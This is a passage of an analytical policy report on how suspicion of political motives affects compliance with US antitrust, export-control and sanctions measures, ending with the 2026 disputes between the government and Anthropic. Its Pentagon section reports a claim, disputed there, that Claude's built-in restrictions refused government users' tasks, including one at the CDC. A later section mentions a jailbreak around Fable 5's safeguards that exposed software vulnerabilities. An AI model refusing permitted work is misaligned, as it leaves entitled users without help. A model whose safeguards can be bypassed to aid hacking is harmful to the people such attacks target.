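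State enforcement can also look partisan. All the states that joined the HPE review had Democratic attorneys general, so Republicans could reasonably ask whether those officials would have examined a Democratic administration's settlement as closely.

### The proposed AI slowdown

AI companies now face a problem like the carmakers'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his proposals the same day.

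Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

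The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own. But their evidence includes a July statement in which senior AI employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If those employees are right, companies are least likely to choose the option the plaintiffs accept.

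To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and executives who praise a proposal have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. If they did agree, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. It held that courts cannot excuse a restriction on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Joint safety testing is easier to defend because courts would usually weigh its benefits for competition against any harm instead of condemning it outright.

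This distinction may explain an apparent disagreement between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start working on safety. But OpenAI also asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could be illegal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Altman may have thought that companies could start with shared standards and tests without legal protection, but would need it to limit the pace of development.

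Legal uncertainty may already be discouraging less controversial cooperation. According to an article in Just Security, companies' lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing. Much of the evidence comes from the companies and their employees, who would benefit from looser rules. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

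Critics with very different politics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later described the exemption request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but suggested their own structure for safety talks. These critics suspect a commercial motive rather than a partisan one, but the suspicion could still make it harder for companies to cooperate on safety.

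Clearer guidance from regulators might reduce the uncertainty without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether cooperation on AI safety fits within existing antitrust law or needs such guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). CEI, a free-market advocacy group, points out that officials withdrew the old guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, and asks for new ones that cover AI safety. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could also protect safety cooperation by law, as it has done for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

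Guidance from regulators would not stop consumers from suing, and the next administration could withdraw it. Congress could give companies firmer protection, but too broad a law might also protect a cartel. If officials instead granted waivers case by case, they could approve cooperation among companies they liked and investigate the same cooperation among their critics.

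## Export controls and the suspicion of political bargaining

Export controls let officials decide which foreign customers may buy products that could endanger national security. Officials can also agree to relax the controls in trade negotiations, which leads people to suspect that the stated danger is a pretext. People usually suspect that the real motive is a trade deal or a favour to a company rather than party advantage, so these disputes are only indirect evidence about perceived partisanship. But they include some of the best-documented examples of large companies and foreign governments doubting the reason for a security measure and having to decide whether to obey it.

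### How export licensing works

A company that wants to export a controlled American product must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS can require a licence for a type of product, such as chips above a certain performance, or for any sale to a company on its blacklist, the Entity List. It can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). BIS used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it used one against Anthropic in June 2026.

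The controls still apply after a product leaves the United States. A Malaysian data centre may need American permission to resell its chips, and a Taiwanese factory may need permission to sell chips it made with American tools. But BIS has few officers abroad, and they cannot inspect a foreign company's premises unless its government agrees. In 2022, BIS announced that it would blacklist companies whose governments kept delaying inspections. China then allowed more inspections, and BIS took some Chinese companies off a watch list.

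The United States also depends on allies that make products China could buy instead. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, produce machines that chip factories need, and in 2023 both agreed to restrict sales. Their companies lose business as a result, so these governments need to believe the danger is real, or at least that refusing would be worse for them than agreeing.

Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company that suspects a political motive therefore has even less chance of proving it than AT&T had in its merger case.

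A government that trades away a restriction may sincerely consider the sale risky but accept the risk in return for something it values more. The conditions it sets are better evidence of its motives than the trade itself, because inspections and limits on what a customer may buy can make a sale safer in a way that a share of the revenue cannot.

### The ZTE ban

In 2017, the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE admitted breaking US export law by supplying equipment to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to pay $892 million. In April 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips, so it stopped most of its operations within weeks.

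Trump then announced that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast", according to TechCentral's *Trump reverses course on China's ZTE* (2018). In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the settlement had nothing to do with trade negotiations, although Trump had suggested otherwise a few weeks earlier, according to FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*.

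Ross's security argument was stronger than his denial. He said that the monitors, the money in escrow and the threat of a renewed ban would let his department protect national security (Thompson Hine, 2018). Those conditions addressed ZTE's earlier violations, and a bankrupt ZTE could not have put up the money or accepted monitors. But Republican Senator Marco Rubio objected that the deal might stop sales to Iran and North Korea but would do nothing about espionage (Thompson Hine, 2018).

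Senators from both parties tried to reverse the settlement through a defence bill, according to the law firm Wiley's *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*. Congress dropped that attempt and restricted federal purchases of ZTE's equipment instead. The federal judge in Texas supervising ZTE's probation from its 2017 guilty plea extended the probation because of the same false statements.

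Allies seem to have relied on their own assessments of ZTE. Britain's cyber security agency warned telecommunications companies against using its equipment when the American ban became public, and Australia excluded it from 5G networks that August, after the United States had lifted the ban. ZTE's near-collapse strengthened calls in China for the country to make its own chips. ZTE obeyed because it could not survive without American suppliers, whatever it thought of the motive.

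### The Huawei extradition case

On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran and putting the bank at risk of breaking US sanctions. Ten days later, President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if he thought it would help national security or a trade deal with China.

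John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, told senators that his department enforced the law and did not handle trade. Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, warned against politicising extradition, but Canada continued with the case. China had detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, the day before Trump's interview, so his comments cannot have caused the detentions, though they may have encouraged China to think that pressure would work.

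Meng's lawyers argued that Trump had made her a bargaining chip and that extraditing her would be an abuse of the court's process. The Canadian government's lawyers replied that he had never intervened and was no longer president. The judge never decided whether to extradite her. In September 2021, Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors in which she accepted that she had made false statements to the bank. The United States withdrew its extradition request, and China released the two Canadians.

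Canada cooperated for almost three years, despite serious harm to itself, even though an American president had publicly offered to give up the case as part of a deal. Its treaty obligations and independent courts probably made it hard to stop cooperating. A government with more discretion might have stopped sooner.

Britain's treatment of Huawei also suggests that allies can respond to an export control's practical effects without accepting its justification. In January 2020, Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks despite American objections. It reversed the decision that July, after new US export rules threatened Huawei's supply of chips and British officials concluded they could no longer be confident in the security of its future equipment.

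### Nvidia's sales to China

Since 2022, the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, mainly because the Chinese military could use them. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Three months later, the administration signalled that it would allow sales as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). In August, it asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue from those sales (Caixin Global, 2025).

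In December 2025, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for 25% of the proceeds (Caixin Global, 2025). Critics had questioned the earlier 15% payment because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to Analytics India Magazine, officials planned to collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips passed through the United States for inspection. Nvidia had little reason to challenge a payment that reopened a huge market.

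Trump said the conditions protected national security and that the policy would support American jobs and taxpayers. The policy still barred sales of the newest chips and required BIS to approve each customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips. If he is right, allowing some sales could serve American security. But that argument does not require the government to take a share of the revenue, and taking one gives officials a financial reason to approve more sales.

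BIS's vetting of customers is also disputed. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) reports that BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s by November 2026, and that reporters found no visible presence at the listed addresses of two of them. BIS says it reviews every application for security risks. But its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

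At a hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". Meeks pointed out that BIS had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), said the department had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with China. A unit of ZTE was among the companies that had just been approved to buy advanced American chips.

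Suspicion grew in November, when Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and Trump said he had "made the deal". *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Democratic Senator Chuck Schumer linked the gift to Trump's handling of the affair. None of this proves that the gift influenced an export licence.

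Republicans were suspicious too, so dislike of the president's party cannot explain all of the criticism. Three Republican committee chairmen in the House said questions about national security remained after Huang's return. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Republican chairman Tim Scott described the issue as a rare point of agreement between the parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

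#### How China and its neighbours responded

In 2025, Chinese officials warned companies against buying the H20 chip, citing security concerns. The Financial Times reported that they had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of selling it was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This is a rare case in which an official's stated motive may have directly changed a foreign government's behaviour, although China also wanted to support its own chipmakers.

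By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). China's reluctance kept many of these chips out of the country, which was the aim of the original American ban.

Chinese officials have also adapted to a president who makes deals. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, expects Beijing to keep relying on personal diplomacy with Trump, according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). HPE made a similar choice when it hired well-connected advisers.

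Some of China's neighbours continued to help enforce the controls. In July 2025, around the time Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. It cooperated despite public doubts about American motives, perhaps because it wanted to keep its own access to the chips.

### European companies and the Iran sanctions

The strongest evidence that a security measure can work without legitimacy comes from Iran. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, European countries, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, arguing that it was too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and European governments wanted to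 preserve the deal.

Britain's ambassador in Washington, Kim Darroch, suspected a partisan motive. In a leaked cable, he wrote that Trump seemed to be acting for "ideological and personality reasons", because the agreement was Barack Obama's.

The renewed sanctions threatened foreign companies as well as American ones. A European company that did business with Iran could lose access to American customers and banks, even if its trade with Iran was legal in Europe. In August 2018, the EU updated its 1996 blocking statute to forbid European companies from obeying these sanctions without permission. The statute also lets companies sue for losses caused by the sanctions.

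Most large European companies with business in Iran obeyed the United States anyway. The French oil company Total left a major gas project, and Maersk, Siemens, Daimler and the owner of Peugeot ended or reduced their operations there. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

Total's finances make the decision easy to understand. It had spent less than €40 million on the gas project but had more than $10 billion invested in the United States, and American banks took part in over 90% of its financing. The penalties for breaking European law were also small. Germany's maximum fine was €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions. An article on Conflict of Laws suggests that many companies might find it more pragmatic to pay the European fine. It cites Meng's arrest as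 evidence that the United States was willing to prosecute individuals too.

Companies with no American operations also had reason to obey, because business with Iran would probably involve dollars, according to Sanctions Association (2020). The statute could help them recover fines but could not protect them from criminal charges or restore their access to credit. Mondaq's *Blocked Out* emphasises the role of banks, whose compliance departments had grown much larger since 1996. Banks can refuse suspicious payments before any American official gets involved. In terms of the compliance rule, detection was likely and the penalty was enormous, so legitimacy had little effect on whether companies complied.

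European courts did little to change this. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Iran's Bank Melli in 2018. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a civil case. If the evidence suggested a company had obeyed US sanctions, it would have to show another reason for cancelling (Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update*, 2022). But the court also told judges to consider whether enforcing the statute would harm the company disproportionately. German courts later accepted even speculative exposure to US penalties as an excuse, and Dutch prosecutors declined to pursue a company that had reported its Iranian exports to US authorities, according to Tehran Bureau.

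#### Workarounds and alternative payment channels

Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without sending money through the usual banks. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Despite its government backing, large companies would not risk their American business to use it.

China had more success because it used small Chinese refineries and banks that did little business in the United States. The threat of losing the American market was weak for these companies, so they kept buying Iranian oil or handling the payments.

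The dispute also gave other governments a reason to prepare for the next one. China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021. The same year, the European Commission said it would consider amending the EU's statute to deter foreign sanctions more effectively, according to its *What is the blocking statute?* In 2023, the EU adopted a broader law that allows it to retaliate against economic coercion, though Chinese pressure on Lithuania was also an important reason for it.

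The long-term harm to the United States is hard to quantify. The dollar's share of the world's official currency reserves fell from about 63% at the end of 2017 to about 58% at the end of 2024, but the decline had started before the Iran dispute. The 2022 sanctions on Russia then gave some governments a much stronger reason to look for alternatives.

The EU's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that the dispute over Iran did limited damage to cooperation with the United States. Despite their resentment over Iran, European governments joined the United States in imposing extensive sanctions on Russia only four years later, because they agreed about the danger.

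### Chip smuggling and enforcement

Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

High prices are clear evidence of a profit motive. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person cited by AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Prices rose partly because Beijing was holding up H200s that the United States had agreed to sell, so some of the unofficial trade may be evading Chinese rules rather than American ones.

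No comparable evidence links smuggling to beliefs about American motives. Smuggling was already widespread under Joe Biden, before the revenue-sharing deals. A better test would be whether smuggling increased after a controversial decision while prices stayed the same, but nobody has figures reliable enough to check.

Bargaining could still weaken deterrence without making anyone feel less obliged to obey. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A smuggler could reasonably wonder whether a future trade deal would make the same shipment legal. In July 2026, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga complained that BIS guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said companies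 without a licence should report the violation themselves. They have less reason to do so if they expect officials to overlook it.

BIS has strengthened its enforcement in some ways. It says it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, although the hiring figure does not subtract people who left. Members of both parties have objected to proposed cuts to its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

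Cooperation with industry has declined. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes BIS as engaging less with companies. Exporters often know their customers better than officials do, so BIS could lose useful warnings by engaging less, even if exporters trust its motives.

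### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from getting AI chips or computing power through other countries. The rule would have placed few limits on chip exports to 18 close partners, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the existing bans on exports to countries such as China. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

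The rule had opponents outside the Republican Party. The European Commission objected that it treated some EU members as close partners while others faced caps. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret in the administration's last days, and contrasted it with the policies of Trump's first term. Nvidia's argument gave Trump a reason to see repeal as a break with his predecessor as well as a benefit to business.

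The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Mayer Brown describes this as a non-enforcement policy. Rozenshtein is therefore mistaken in writing that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. Companies that had postponed their preparations saved money, which may encourage them to wait again when an administration issues a major rule shortly before leaving office.

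Export controls can survive a change of party. Biden kept and tightened Trump's restrictions on Huawei, and Trump kept the core of Biden's 2022 limits on chip sales to China but allowed exceptions. Those measures had support in both parties and were already in force. The Diffusion Rule was easier to abandon because it burdened friendly countries and its main requirements had not taken effect.

Kessler said in July 2026 that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule was not worth replacing because it would have held back the global AI industry. But the problem it addressed remained, and the House had already passed a bill in January to control foreign access to American chips over the internet. On November 16, BIS restricted sales to certain third-party data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale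 of AI chips abroad* (2026). The new rule also covers some remote access to computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Trump administration had therefore returned to part of the Diffusion Rule's aim 22 months after that rule was issued, and companies had to prepare for different requirements.

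## US restrictions on AI companies in 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration twice restricted an AI developer directly, rather than indirectly through chip controls. In February and March, it excluded Anthropic from military work and told other agencies to stop using its products. In June, it stopped foreigners from using two of the company's models. Each time, the government gave security reasons, and Anthropic's supporters suspected that officials were punishing a critic.

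### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself. The Pentagon accepted those limits when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

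Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop them. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

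The government argued that the military could not depend on a supplier that wanted a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and a question an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

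Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It said it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei also suspected a political motive, writing in a staff memo published by The Information that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its limits.

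### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

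| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the Pentagon's designation under one law | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
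| Was the procedure fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, because it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

The courts disagreed partly because the laws they applied were worded differently. Lin thought that Congress had been worried about hostile actors such as foreign spies and terrorists, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by bargaining stubbornly. The appeals court, applying a broader law, reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work when needed.

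Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought even the broader law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the free speech question, according to Reason. At the hearing in May, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, Law&Crime reported.

The courts also read the evidence differently. Government lawyers most often cited a refusal involving the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice. She also gave weight to evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

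Finally, the courts assessed the government's motives differently. Lin found that criticism was a substantial reason for the measures as a whole, and required officials to prove they would have acted the same way without it. The appeals court found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, noting that the company had argued for limits on AI for years without punishment. The Pentagon had continued negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when he rejected its terms.

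That timing does not show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or retaliating for its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the contract term and criticised it. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence, since the refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not use it for civilian work. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for the wider measures but weaker for the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, which is the only measure the appeals court reviewed.

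Lin found that officials had punished criticism, which is not quite the same as trying to help a political party. Trump's description of the company as "radical left" is more direct evidence of a partisan motive. The appeals court, referring to Hegseth's rhetoric, wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful.

The judges may look partisan too. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, who dissented.

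On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

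### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide.

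Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. David Sacks, previously Trump's chief AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the order as a reluctant last resort.

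Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Both accounts may be right about what the tester found. Someone who uses a jailbreak to find minor vulnerabilities might later use it to find serious ones, so officials could reasonably have worried about more than the demonstration. But if other public models could do the same, restricting only Anthropic's would do little to protect anyone. Outsiders could not judge which argument was stronger because the government had not published its evidence.

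The Commerce Department issued the order without the review by other departments that export licences normally undergo. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that letters to individual companies do not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments.

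Hegseth gave people more reason to suspect the order was revenge by celebrating it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

Revenge against Anthropic is a less complete explanation because the government later asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model that same month, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Trump's political operation. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and the government may have wanted to answer complaints that it had singled out Anthropic.

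Second, the conditions for lifting the order on June 30 matched the stated danger. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. None of the reported conditions concerned the Pentagon dispute or the company's public statements. But Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, so the government kept leverage over a company that was still suing it.

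### Public obedience and possible evasion

Anthropic's response to the June order fits deterrence theory, since defiance would have been obvious and the threatened penalties were criminal. If Sacks's account is right, the company had just refused an informal request to fix or withdraw the same model. Its managers are unlikely to have started trusting the government in the meantime, so the threat of punishment probably changed their decision.

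OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "quite" what OpenAI considered optimal. By then, developers had seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern about the model, so its cooperation does not show how much it trusted the officials.

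Many companies obeyed Hegseth's February order more fully than the law required. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with fears and doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract stopped using Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Several law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

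The Justice Department later told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Fear of losing government business seems to have persuaded some companies to follow an order that the government's own lawyers would not fully defend, and those companies' opinions of the motive behind it made little visible difference.

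Neither episode can show whether suspicion led to hidden evasion. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's foreign employees kept using the models after the June order barred them from doing so, but the government has not reported inspecting the company's access records. A contractor that kept using Claude after February would also have had little reason to disclose it.

Anthropic is also a poor guide to how other companies would behave. It was fighting the government in court and preparing to go public, so getting caught in a violation would have been unusually damaging. A smaller developer with less to lose might act differently.

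Events did not clearly confirm the earlier prediction that suspicion would reduce voluntary help before it reduced obedience. In April, a month after suing the government, Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos to defend important software. It briefed senior officials before giving outsiders access and helped national security agencies for free. If Reuters's source is right, it also let the government test Fable 5 in advance. The company had its own reasons to help, because cooperation supported its argument in court that it was not an adversary. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have shared more with a government it trusted.

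### Who objected, and on what grounds

Criticism of the government came from across the political spectrum. In the D.C. Circuit case, outside groups and individuals filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein, whose account of the June order appears above, also filed a brief. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the filers are not a representative sample of the public. Polls on the two disputes were more mixed.

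Most critics objected to the government's methods or reasoning rather than accusing it of favouring a party:

- **Civil liberties groups** focused on the constitution. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the administration's approach to AI safety was "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.
- **Free-market analysts** worried about unpredictability. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argued that unexplained export orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They said this was a problem even for people who disagreed with Anthropic about regulation.
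- **Security specialists** disputed the need for the order. More than 80, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it.
- **AI executives** told Politico that they considered Trump's case-by-case approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. The industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign in the hope of less regulation.

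Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute they had no part in. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off a model a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. A European customer could agree even if they believed Lutnick was sincere, since a sincere government can also cut off access overnight. The damage abroad is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a perceived partisan motive.

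The government could have reduced the suspicion by explaining itself. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. Such guidance would have let other developers check their own models and let outsiders see whether officials applied the same test to everyone, though it would not have proved good faith.

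### More power, but less certain cooperation

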